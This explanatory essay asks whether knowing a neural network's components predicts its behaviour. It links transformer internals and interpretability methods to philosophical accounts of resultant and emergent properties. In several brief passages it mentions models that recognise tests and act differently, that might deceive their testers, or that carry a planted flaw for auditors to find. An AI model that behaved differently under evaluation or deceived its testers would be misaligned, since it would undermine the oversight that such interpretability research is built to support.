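# Whether understanding a neural network's components predicts its overall behaviour: resultant and emergent properties

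## Networks, their components and what counts as predicting behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network by identifying its parts, what each one computes, and how they combine to produce an output. Most of this work now concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Part of its appeal is the hope that researchers who know what the parts do can predict what the whole network will do, including in situations where nobody has tried it yet. Whether they can is partly a matter for experiment and partly an old philosophical question about which properties of a whole follow from its parts (the "resultant" ones) and which in some sense don't (the "emergent" ones).

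### From text to a next-token distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps. For the three-word text "Mercury is small", with one token to a word, that gives:

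$$P(\text{Mercury is small})=P(\text{Mercury})\times P(\text{is}\mid\text{Mercury})\times P(\text{small}\mid\text{Mercury is})$$

A program generates text, such as an essay or a page of computer code, by repeatedly drawing one token from the distribution, appending it, and running the model again on the longer text.

Suppose the text is a multiple-choice question: "Which planet has the shortest year? A. Venus, B. Mercury, C. Mars, D. Earth. Answer:". The model gives 90% to "B", 4.5% to "A", and spreads the rest over everything else in its vocabulary. (These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented.)

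The model calculates these percentages using its weights, numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterwards. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. A transformer first uses a table to convert each token into a vector, a list of numbers that ranges in length from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96. Each layer contains two blocks, and each block adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but is the only way for layers to affect one another.

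The first block in a layer holds the attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. At the last position, after "Answer:", a head scores each position so far and turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. It then mixes the contents of those positions in those proportions and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one set of weights determines which positions the head attends to, and a separate set determines what it copies from them. In the planet question, some head might put nearly all its attention on the letter "B" and so carry that letter to the last position, where the model must produce its answer.

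The second block, the feedforward block or MLP, works on each position separately and consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function (a common one, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero). It then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream. One can think of a neuron as a pattern detector with an attached output. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

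After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials to give probabilities.

Because each block adds to the stream, the logit for "B" is a sum, with one term for each head, one for each feedforward block and one for the original token vector. A normalising step rescales the stream, but the scale is a fixed number for any one input, so the terms still add. If one head adds 2.0 to the lead of "B" over "A", one feedforward block adds 1.5 and everything else subtracts 0.5, the lead is 3.0. Since $e^{3}\approx 20$, "B" is then about 20 times as likely as "A".

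That looks like a whole that is simply the sum of its parts, and at the last step it is. But each term depends on what earlier components put into the stream, so the 2.0 isn't a fixed property of the head. Take out something in an early layer and the later terms move as well. Ferrando and colleagues show the structure in a stripped-down model with two layers, one head in each, and nothing left of the heads but the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ by which they copy. With $x$ for the input and $U$ for the final matrix, the output is

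$$x(I+W_1)(I+W_2)U = xU + xW_1U + xW_2U + xW_1W_2U$$

The last term is the effect of the second head acting on what the first one wrote, so it belongs to neither head alone. A two-layer network has one such joint term, but a network with 96 layers of this kind would have $2^{96}$ terms in all, of which only 97 involve fewer than two heads. Most of the others may be negligible, but that has to be checked. Real transformers are more complicated, because attention scores and neurons respond nonlinearly to the stream, so the expansion can no longer be written in fixed matrices.

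### Components, and the tools for finding them

A component is any part of a network that someone picks out for study. Weights, neurons, heads and layers are part of a network's design, but they may not be the right units for an explanation. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks don't naturally divide into these units. So researchers also look for units that weren't designed.

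The main component is the feature, a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations (the numbers that flow through it on a given run). Examples could include "this question is about astronomy" and "the right option is B". There is no settled definition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, expect that turning a feature up or down should change the related behaviour, not just that the two should correlate. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent ones, whether or not humans have a word for them. On their definition, a researcher could list all of a model's features without being able to interpret them.

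A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out a task or one step of it. For the planet question, it might consist of some neurons that favour Mercury, a head that finds the letter next to Mercury, and another head that copies this letter to the end.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some property, such as whether the right option is B. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each direction is a feature. Sparse autoencoders are meant to deal with superposition, in which a model packs more features into its activations than they have dimensions.

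The other two methods intervene on the network. Ablation removes a component, or replaces its output with zero or an average, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from a different input. For example, a researcher can record what the suspected letter-copying head produces on a version of the question in which Mercury is option C, and insert that into the run on the original question. If the answer switches from "B" to "C", the head was carrying the letter.

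### What is left to predict when the weights are known

A model's weights are a complete description of it. For a given prompt, they determine the whole output distribution, and only the draw from it is random. Running the model is therefore a method of prediction that never fails, and no theory of features or circuits will be more accurate.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. No explanation could predict a model's behaviour more accurately than a second copy of the model, so an explanation must be useful for something besides accuracy. Elhage and colleagues compare explaining a network to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A programmer can already run the compiled program, but the source code also lets her work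 out what it will do on 29 February without waiting for that date, and find which line to change if she wants it to behave differently.

An explanation in terms of components adds something to running the model if it gives the answer with less computation, covers inputs nobody can sample, or lets people predict what would happen if the model were different. People don't strictly need to understand it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* aims for an algorithm that takes a formal explanation of a network and uses it to estimate the network's average behaviour. The explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. Such an explanation is very different from a readable account of a letter-copying head, and one can have either without the other. Both should be judged by whether they improve on what one could do without them.

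### Five targets, and what a forecast has to beat

"Predicting behaviour" can mean predicting at least five things: average performance, rare outputs, responses to unseen inputs, the effects of changing a component, and the effects of more training or a larger scale. An explanation that predicts one of these well can be useless for predicting another.

One behaviour to predict is average performance, meaning the share of questions like the one about Mercury that the model answers correctly. Random sampling estimates this share well without any insight into the network. If the true share is 80%, a thousand randomly chosen questions will estimate it with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and four thousand will halve that error. To improve on sampling, an explanation has to reach the same precision with less computation, or better precision with the same computation. Researchers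 connected with the Alignment Research Center conjecture that this is always possible in principle. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents their "matching sampling principle" as the conjecture that an algorithm that exploits a network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well.

Sampling gets much weaker when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one question in a billion makes the model reply with a threat instead of a letter. One run on that question gives the probability of every possible next token, however small, so the difficulty is finding the question. A tester who tries a million questions at random has about one chance in a thousand of hitting such a case, and will almost certainly report a rate of zero. By the usual measure, zero is a very good estimate, because it is off by only a billionth. The forum post *ARC's outperforming random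 sampling explained* illustrates this with a combination lock. Guessing that a random combination never opens the lock takes no work and is almost exactly right. A method should therefore be compared with both sampling and a guess of zero, and scored on whether it gets the order of magnitude right. A model that handles a billion questions a day would make about one threat a day, where an estimate of zero predicts none. The stakes can be higher, as in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, where the quantity to estimate is how often a model will cause a catastrophe.

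Two models that do equally well on a test may respond differently to unseen inputs. If the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is Mercury, and Mercury is also the longest of the four planet names listed, a model that has learned to choose the longest option gives the same answer as one that has learned some astronomy. The two may get the same score on a test where right answers tend to be long, but they give different answers when asked which of the four planets people live on. Barez and colleagues count this among the limits of testing by behaviour alone, along with the possibility that a model recognises a test and acts differently in it. Anyone can run a question that has already been thought of, so prediction matters for questions that nobody has thought of and for conditions that a tester cannot reproduce.

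The baseline for this third target is what a careful reader could predict from a transcript of the model's earlier answers and any reasoning it wrote out before giving them. Barez and colleagues define the "explanation utility" of an account as the probability that people predict the model correctly with the explanation, minus the probability that they do so without it. This difference depends on what the people without the explanation are given. Someone who reads two hundred past answers may notice the preference for long options without examining any neurons. If the comparison group doesn't get the transcript, the explanation's measured utility can include predictions that people could have made from the transcript alone.

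Instead of predicting what deleting the letter-copying head would do, researchers can delete it and run the model on a sample of questions, which is quick for one head. But a model with a thousand heads has 499,500 pairs of them, and far more sets of three or four, so nobody can test every combination and a reliable forecast would save a lot of work. The forecast would be more useful still if it covered side effects, such as whether the model could still keep track of a lettered list in a contract. If researchers found the head by ablating it and watching the score fall, "ablating this head lowers the score" describes what they observed. It becomes a prediction when they apply it to a new kind of question, or to a combination of changes they haven't made. Barez and colleagues also recommend ablating random components of the same size for comparison, since damage anywhere in the model may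 lower the score.

The last target is a model that doesn't exist yet, either the same model after more training or a larger one from the same recipe. Sharkey and colleagues list predicting when a model might learn specific abilities among the goals of the field. Since the future model can't be run, the baseline is a curve drawn through the scores of smaller models or earlier stages of training and extended. If successive models get 40%, 50% and 60% of the multiple-choice questions right, extending the curve gives 70% for the next, and an account of their circuits that also gives 70% adds nothing to the forecast. If the scores are 25%, 25% and 25%, which is what guessing among four options yields, the curve gives 25% again. If the next model then scores 70%, predicting that would have required finding a partly formed mechanism in the earlier models, perhaps a head that already copies letters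 reliably but doesn't yet receive information from earlier components about which letter to copy.

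## Resultant and emergent properties in philosophy

Long before anyone built a neural network, philosophers used examples from mechanics, chemistry and biology to ask how far the parts of a thing predict the behaviour of the whole. Could someone who had studied hydrogen and oxygen separately, and never seen water, have worked out that it would be liquid at room temperature? The words "resultant" and "emergent" come from attempts to answer questions like this. Philosophers at first used them without distinguishing the idea that a whole isn't the sum of its parts from the idea that nobody could have predicted it, and they took about a century to separate the two.

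### Mill on forces and chemicals

*Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of Mill's *System of Logic* (1843), starts with two forces pushing one body. If one force alone would move it three metres north in a given time, and the other would move it four metres east, together they leave it three metres north and four metres east of where it began. It would have ended up in the same place if they had acted one after the other. Mill used "Composition of Causes" for the principle that the joint effect of several causes is the sum of their separate effects, and he counted subtraction as a kind of sum. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the water level stays the same, although the stream and the drain each do what they would have done alone.

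In chemical reactions, the effects of separate causes don't simply add up. Mill pointed out that water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and that the taste of lead acetate isn't the taste of lead plus the taste of acetic acid. He called laws of this kind "heteropathic", and commentators call the additive kind "homopathic". He thought this difference explained why people can do mechanics by deduction, while chemists have to mix two substances to find out what they will do together. Addition can also fail when there is more of a single cause. In Mill's example, a certain quantity of heat expands a body, twice as much melts it, and three times as much decomposes it.

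An object can have both resultant and emergent properties. Water weighs exactly as much as the hydrogen and oxygen that formed it, but its other properties are not sums of theirs. In a later chapter of *A System of Logic*, Mill suggested that without this match in weight, nobody would have thought of water as a compound.

Mill thought that prediction might still become possible where addition fails. Chemists already knew some rules about which compounds would form and in what proportions. For instance, two dissolved salts will exchange ingredients whenever the exchange produces something insoluble. Mill thought such rules suggested that fixed principles might link the heteropathic laws to the laws of the ingredients, and he hoped that chemistry would one day become a deductive science. But he claimed that no one could ever predict from knowledge of gelatine and fibrin that a tongue can taste.

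### Lewes, Morgan and Alexander

George Henry Lewes introduced the terms "resultant" and "emergent" in *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, Lewes called an effect resultant if one can calculate it by adding or subtracting its causes, as with weight, and emergent if it is new in kind and so can't be calculated this way. His examples of emergent properties included mental properties, which arise from processes in the nervous system but don't belong to any part of them.

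The biologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan built a theory of evolution on this distinction. In *Emergence*, the opening lecture of *Emergent Evolution* (1923), he illustrated it with carbon disulphide. Twelve grams of carbon and 64 grams of sulphur make 76 grams of the compound, and this total could have been predicted before any of the compound existed. Morgan claimed that nobody could have predicted some of the compound's other properties. (It is a volatile liquid, though carbon and sulphur are both solids.) He described Mill and Lewes as contrasting properties that are "additive and subtractive only, and predictable" with properties that are new and unpredictable. That description omits properties that are predictable but not additive.

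Morgan considered an objection to his own view. People had to weigh things to learn that weights add, so weight would seem to be unpredictable too. He replied that an emergent property expresses a new kind of relation among the parts. Someone who had observed only things without this relation could not have learned about it. This reply works only if the relation is new and not a complicated case of familiar ones, which Morgan hypothesized but didn't prove.

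Samuel Alexander, whose *Space, Time and Deity* appeared in 1920, agreed that new qualities such as life have no explanation and that we must accept them with "natural piety". Unlike Morgan, he didn't think that physical events run differently in a living body. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* reports his view that a calculator of unlimited power, given the laws of physics and the state of the universe before life, could predict where all matter would later be, but not that some of it would be alive or conscious. So on Alexander's account, a thing can have an emergent quality even if all its movements are predictable.

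### Broad's criterion

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave the most exact version. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, considered a whole that consists of parts A, B and C in an arrangement R, which he wrote as R(A, B, C). A characteristic property of this whole is emergent if:

- every whole with parts of the same kinds in the same kind of arrangement has the property;
- A, B and C can also occur in arrangements of other kinds;
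- nobody could deduce the property, "even in theory", from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C "in isolation or in other wholes" that are not of the form R(A, B, C).

A mechanist, in Broad's sense, accepts everything here except the claim that the deduction is impossible.

Emergence is lawful because it requires every such whole to have the property. Broad said, for example, that silver and chlorine completely determine the properties of silver chloride, in the sense that anything with this composition has those properties and nothing else does.

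The phrase "in other wholes" is needed because, as Broad concluded, one can never predict a whole from its parts in isolation, even with a full plan of how they fit together. One also needs to know the rule by which their separate behaviours combine. For example, if one water tap alone delivers five litres a minute and another delivers seven, the two together may not deliver twelve. They may share a pipe, so that each runs more slowly when the other is open. Or one may run hot and the other cold, in which case the volume changes when the water mixes. Even with forces, people had to find out by experiment that the joint effect follows the simple rule Mill described.

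If the criterion allowed only knowledge of the parts in isolation, every property of every whole would be emergent, including the weight of a pile of bricks. Broad avoided this by also allowing knowledge of the parts in other wholes, from which one can learn general rules of combination. The question is then whether those rules apply to a new case. They do for a clock, since someone who has never seen one but knows how springs and pendulums behave elsewhere can work out how it will run from a plan of its insides. Broad thought silver chloride was different, because a chemist could study silver, chlorine and all the other compounds of each and still not know the properties of silver chloride until she examined a sample.

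Broad used the words "even in theory" to set aside human limitations. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and can see atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel can deduce the properties of silver chloride without a sample, but if those properties are emergent, the archangel needs a sample just as a chemist does.

A property can be found only in complex things without being emergent. Only living things have beating hearts, but Broad thought a great many facts about the heartbeat might follow from chemistry, mechanics and the structure of the body. Emergence in his sense also allows some predictions. After examining one sample of silver chloride, a chemist can predict how the next will behave. Broad called the law she relies on "trans-ordinal" because it connects one order of complexity with the next, and he considered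 it as good as any other law for making predictions. Its only peculiarity is that nobody can discover it before observing an instance.

### Why chemistry stopped being an example

Broad said only that *so far as we know* there is no general law from which the properties of compounds follow, and he accepted that apparent emergence in the physical world might always be due to imperfect knowledge of microscopic structure or to bad mathematics. In 1927, two years after his book came out, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. Their calculation was approximate, but it used only the electric forces among two protons and two electrons, and laws that also apply to single atoms.

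The molecule's energy is lower than the sum of the energies that the two atoms have on their own, and this difference holds the molecule together. So Mill and Lewes were right that chemical properties don't simply add. But this no longer showed that the properties couldn't be derived, because the laws that give the energy of one atom also give the energy of two atoms close together.

The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* links the decline of the British emergentists to quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry, and refers to Brian McLaughlin's 1992 work on them. McLaughlin considered their view coherent and compatible with physics. The basic equations of motion take forces as an input without restricting what the forces may be, so there could have been a force that appears only when matter reaches a certain complexity. But he found "not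 a scintilla of evidence" that such a force exists.

Quantum mechanics would help Broad's archangel, who has unlimited mathematical skill, predict chemical behaviour more than it helps working chemists. For nearly all molecules, chemists cannot solve its equations exactly, so they use approximations and check them against samples. Broad dismissed such mathematical difficulties as trivial for his purpose, which was to separate mechanism from emergence, but they can be the main obstacle to making a prediction in practice.

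### Strong emergence and its critics

Philosophers now call a property strongly emergent if it brings fundamentally new powers or laws that the parts and their arrangement don't supply. Strong emergence is therefore incompatible with physicalism, which holds that fundamental physical phenomena wholly constitute and determine everything in nature. The usual candidate is consciousness, and Broad had already made an argument of this type. He thought the archangel could deduce the structure of ammonia and its effect on the lining of the nose, but not how it smells. Quantum chemistry doesn't affect that argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when low-level facts systematically determine it but truths about it don't follow, even in principle, from lower-level truths.

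Kim (2009), in *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible*, argued that Broad's version of this combination may be contradictory. If "deducible" means deducible by humans, then emergence depends on how clever people are. Broad brought in the archangel to avoid this, but a perfect reasoner can deduce whatever the premises entail, so "not deducible" comes to mean "not entailed". Broad also said that the parts and their arrangement completely determine the property. If that means that the facts and laws about the parts entail the property, then it is both entailed and not entailed.

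An emergentist could answer that the determination depends on the trans-ordinal law, which is a law of nature additional to the facts about the parts. Kim considered this reading of Broad and rejected it, because he thought Broad meant that the lower-level facts and laws fix the property by themselves. But Broad explained "completely determined" only as an exceptionless regularity, and he called the law behind it "unique and ultimate". This suggests that the determination depends on the additional law. If so, Broad's position is consistent, though it requires at least one brute law of nature for every emergent property.

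Another objection is that the properties called strongly emergent are not new. If silver and chlorine together produce silver chloride, one might say that silver always had a disposition to produce the compound's properties in the presence of chlorine, and that earlier chemists had an incomplete list of silver's properties. Broad had anticipated something like this. He wrote that one can say either that the elements have innumerable "latent" properties or that there is no general law for combining the properties they show on their own. He thought the choice mattered little, because either way nobody can predict the properties of a compound that nobody has examined.

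### Wimsatt's aggregativity

By contrast, a property can be weakly emergent even if the parts and their arrangement fix everything about the whole. Weak emergence requires no new powers or laws, and accounts differ on what makes a property weakly emergent.

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, began with non-emergent properties, which he called aggregative. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his conditions for aggregativity, from a 1994 paper, as associativity, commutativity, inter-substitutivity, linearity, and invariance under decomposition and reaggregation. All of them concern how rearranging the parts affects a property of the whole.

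The weight of a heap of bricks meets these conditions. It stays the same if you swap two bricks or replace one with another of the same kind. Adding or removing bricks changes the weight only in amount, in proportion to the bricks added or removed. If you divide the heap into smaller heaps, weigh them and add the results, the total is the same however you divided it. The weight also meets the linearity condition, which requires that no part increases or reduces another's contribution to the property, because no brick makes another heavier or lighter.

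An arch made from the same bricks still has an aggregative weight, but its ability to carry a load isn't aggregative. If you take out the top brick, the arch falls down instead of carrying slightly less. On Wimsatt's account, the arch's strength is an emergent property, even though an engineer can calculate how much the arch will carry before anyone builds it. Emergence of this kind is common and comes in degrees, since a property may meet some of the conditions and fail others. It also depends on how the whole is divided into parts.

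### Bedau's weak emergence

In papers of 1997 and 2010, Mark Bedau made prediction part of the definition of emergence again. He calls a property weakly emergent if one can derive it from the earlier states of the parts and the rules that govern them, but only by simulation, which means taking the state of every part and applying the rules step by step until the property appears.

The Game of Life, a simple simulation devised by the mathematician John Conway, illustrates this. Each square on an endless grid is either alive or dead. At every step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. A pattern of five live squares called the glider reappears after four steps, moved one square diagonally. You can therefore work out that a lone glider will be 1,000 squares away along the diagonal after 4,000 steps, without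 running any of them. Because this shortcut exists, the glider's position isn't weakly emergent. Another pattern, the R-pentomino, also starts with five live squares, but people had to run it to find out that it grows into a large, untidy population that settles down only after 1,103 steps.

It is hard to show that simulation is the *only* way to predict the outcome. Even if nobody knows a shortcut for the R-pentomino, one may exist. Mathematicians have proved that no single procedure can tell, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether it will eventually die out, but this doesn't settle how much work a particular pattern requires. A claim that something is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense is therefore often provisional, since someone may refute it by finding a faster method.

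### Does "emergent" only record ignorance?

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that calling a property emergent only describes what people can derive from the theories they have at the time. The history of chemistry seems to support them, since Broad considered the properties of compounds emergent in 1925, and a few years later they had largely ceased to be so. Their objection also applies to anyone who defines emergence as surprise, because a property that surprised everyone in 1990 may no longer surprise anyone, even though the thing itself hasn't changed.

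The objection that emergence only reflects our ignorance has less force against the more careful definitions. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that Broad treated unpredictability as a consequence of emergence, not as its definition. If silver chloride had obeyed a law of its own, its properties would have been emergent whether or not anyone tried to predict them. Broad was probably wrong about the chemistry, but his claim was still about silver chloride rather than about what chemists knew. Similarly, an arch falls down without its top brick however much the engineer knows. And if there is no shortcut to predicting the outcome of a process, a better mathematician can't skip any steps, and a faster computer only gets through them sooner. The objection does apply when someone takes the absence of a known shortcut as proof that none exists.

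Other critics appeal to parsimony. They argue that if the parts and the laws of physics fix everything about a tornado, there is no need to add the tornado and its properties to the list of things that exist. One could instead say that only particles exist, and that "tornado" is a convenient word for a pattern in which some of them move. Defenders of weak emergence reply that a tornado keeps its shape and path even though air and dust constantly pass through it, and that meteorologists can understand how it works without any particle physics. The critics can accept this and still deny that usefulness to people settles what exists. The dispute doesn't affect prediction, because both sides agree that meteorologists should keep tracking tornadoes.

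Kim raised a related problem about causes. If the state of someone's neurons is enough to make her reach for a glass of water, her thirst seems to have no causal role left. One reply is that thirst has only some of the neurons' causal powers, and that this is why it can be the better explanation. Had a few neurons fired differently, she would still have been thirsty and reached for the glass, so her thirst, rather than the exact state of those neurons, made the difference.

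### An exclusive-or network

A very small neural network brings out how much depends on the definition. Exclusive-or is the rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The following network computes it, with ReLU again turning negative numbers into zero:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

The network has two hidden neurons, so called because they are between the inputs and the output. The first computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and the second computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$. The network's output is the first value minus twice the second.

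| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Contribution of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ | Contribution of $-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

On Mill's account, whether the Composition of Causes holds here depends on what one takes the causes to be. If they are the two inputs, it fails. Each input alone raises the output by 1, so together they should raise it by 2, but they leave it at 0. If the causes are the two hidden neurons, the principle holds exactly. When both inputs are 1, one neuron alone would give an output of 2 and the other alone would give −2, and the two together give 0. As with the stream and the drain, both causes have their full effect even though nothing seems to happen.

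For Broad, the network's behaviour is mechanistic, like a clock's, and not emergent, even though the effects of the inputs don't add. Someone who knew only what each input does by itself could fill in the first three rows of the table but not the fourth, because those rows fit both exclusive-or and ordinary addition. Under Broad's criterion, however, she may also study single neurons with other inputs, learn from other networks how outputs combine, and look at this network's wiring. She can then work out the fourth row without ever running the network.

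Wimsatt's conditions give a more mixed answer, because one property of the network is emergent under them and another is aggregative. The emergent property is that the network computes exclusive-or, where the parts are the hidden neurons. Without the neuron that makes the negative contribution, the network counts how many inputs are 1, which is a different task rather than a weaker version of the same one. If the two output weights, 1 and −2, are exchanged, the outputs become 0, −2, −2 and −3. The aggregative property is the value of $y$ when both inputs are 1, where the parts are the two contributions, 2 and −2. These can be added in any order or grouping, and removing one changes the total by exactly that amount.

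The network's behaviour isn't weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because a little algebra gives a shortcut to predicting it. Write $s$ for the sum of the inputs. When $s$ is between 0 and 1, only the first ReLU is active, so the output is $s$. When $s$ is greater than 1, the output is $s-2(s-1)$, or $2-s$. The output therefore rises in a straight line to 1 and then falls in a straight line. It follows that inputs of 0.3 and 0.9 will give 0.8, that any two positive inputs that add up to 3 will give −1, and that no inputs will give more than 1. Running the network on examples could not establish that last claim, because there are infinitely many inputs to try.

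The network is thus predictable even though it is non-additive in its inputs, a combination that Morgan's description left out. A result can also be additive without being predictable in advance. The lead of "B" over "A" in the planet question was an exact sum, but the only way given to find its terms was to run the model, which already reveals the answer that the sum would be used to predict.

A large language model is much larger than the exclusive-or network, but in both cases programmers wrote the rules for how the parts combine, whereas chemists had to discover how silver and chlorine combine. Broad's archangel could therefore deduce every output distribution from the model's weights, so the outputs cannot be strongly emergent. They can still be emergent in Wimsatt's sense, and most of them surely are. Researchers also use "emergent" in other ways, such as for abilities that larger models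 have and smaller ones lack, and David Krakauer and colleagues have proposed criteria specifically for language models. For anyone who wants to forecast what a model will do, the most important question is Bedau's, which is whether the weights contain anything like the rising and falling line, from which one could read off the model's behaviour on inputs that nobody has run.

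## Arguments that networks can or cannot be understood from their parts

Nobody has proved that large language models do or don't contain such shortcuts. People have argued for both conclusions by comparing networks with the weather, living things, ecosystems and fluids. Several of these arguments are about different kinds of prediction.

### Weather, organisms and other complex systems

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against explaining AI by its mechanisms in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Their main argument goes roughly like this:

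- A complex system has a huge number of components with weak, nonlinear connections, and it has properties that a few of the same components would lack.
- Scientists understand such systems through their high-level properties. Meteorologists don't trace molecules, and few psychologists add up what each neuron contributes to a thought.
- Today's AI models are complex systems.
- So researchers should study them from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, and should assume that the mechanistic approach won't work.

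Scientists often explain a system without referring to its smallest parts, but they still work from parts of a useful size. Weather forecasters ignore individual molecules. Their computers divide the atmosphere into boxes, often several kilometres wide, and apply the physics of air, heat and moisture to each box, step by step. Similarly, a cardiologist explains a heartbeat with valves, chambers and electrical signals, not subatomic particles. If a network's weights are like molecules, its features and circuits might be like the boxes of air. These examples are a good reason not to explain a network weight by weight, but they don't show whether circuits are the right size.

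Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, draw the opposite lesson from biology: its methods can be used to learn how a network works as a whole. They note that testers can't try every input. Methods that explain one output at a time, for example by highlighting the part of a photo that mattered, can't be used to predict what the network will do with the next photo. That requires knowing how the components work together. Biologists have learned this about many systems that nobody designed, by splitting a function into smaller ones, finding the part responsible for each, and intervening to check.

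Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues traced it through five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. They found that some neurons detect short line segments, which later neurons combine into lines and then curves. They tested the neurons on artificial curves with different colours and fillings to rule out that they respond only to particular curved objects. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to detect curves in the same way, and it responded to images much as the original did. The researchers therefore understood the circuit well enough to rebuild it, but detecting curves is only a small part of deciding whether a photo shows a dog.

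The other example comes closer to predicting a whole model's behaviour. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook say that this made the mistake easy to explain and predict, and that ordinary testing would not have revealed it. They don't show that anyone predicted the mistake from the neurons before seeing it, so the case is better evidence for explanation than for prediction.

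A critic could reply that networks don't divide into parts with separate jobs. Kästner and Crook answer that a part may be spread over many neurons, and that systems can be divided to varying degrees, as Herbert Simon had already said of complex systems in general. If so, argument alone can't settle how far a particular network can be divided.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that advanced models are too large to explain fully in terms a person can grasp. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, while a person can absorb perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. They conclude that any explanation people can grasp must leave out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and accidents often happen.

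This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of *everything* a model does. An explanation of one behaviour can be short, as with the curve circuit, and people can use explanations too long to hold in their heads. A programmer can fix a bug in a million lines of code by reading the hundred that matter, but she has to know that the other lines don't matter. In a network, nothing guarantees that a component outside a circuit won't interfere on some unusual input, so I think the objection about edge cases still holds.

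It also counts against representation engineering, the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, in which researchers find a pattern of activity for something like honesty and strengthen or weaken it. A single pattern is a much shorter summary of a model than a circuit diagram, so it probably misses at least as many edge cases.

They add that models often behave much the same after someone removes entire layers, and infer that the organisation of components matters more than the components do. But a circuit also describes how components are organised. And by Wimsatt's conditions, a whole that hardly changes when it loses a part is in that respect closer to an aggregate, such as a heap of bricks, than to a whole that depends on its organisation, such as an arch.

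Critics' evidence from the field's track record is harder to answer. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. When the team slightly changed the task's format, those components no longer accounted for the behaviour as well. Both explanations failed to predict behaviour on new inputs, which is what they most needed to do. These failures make it less likely that the next promising explanation will work on new inputs, though they don't prove that better explanations are impossible.

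A month before that essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers need to see a model's mechanisms. He reasons that they can't predict harmful behaviour from a model's design, because they grow it more than they build it, and can't rely on testing, because a model might deceive its testers. He would bet on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and says Anthropic's goal is to detect most model problems this way by 2027.

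That argument shows why such a scan would be useful, but not that anyone can build it. As evidence that it is possible, Amodei cites the more than 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, though he thinks even a small model may have a billion. He also describes a circuit that gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit explains an answer that anyone could already get by asking the model. A more relevant example is an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to find it without knowing what it was. Several teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. Measuring how much the tools helped would require comparing teams with and without them.

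Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a real MRI scan shows blood flow in brain regions and can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. Flagging a neural network's tendency to deceive would also be a high-level prediction, even if the scan relied on millions of features. The two sides disagree less about what to predict than about whether components help predict it.

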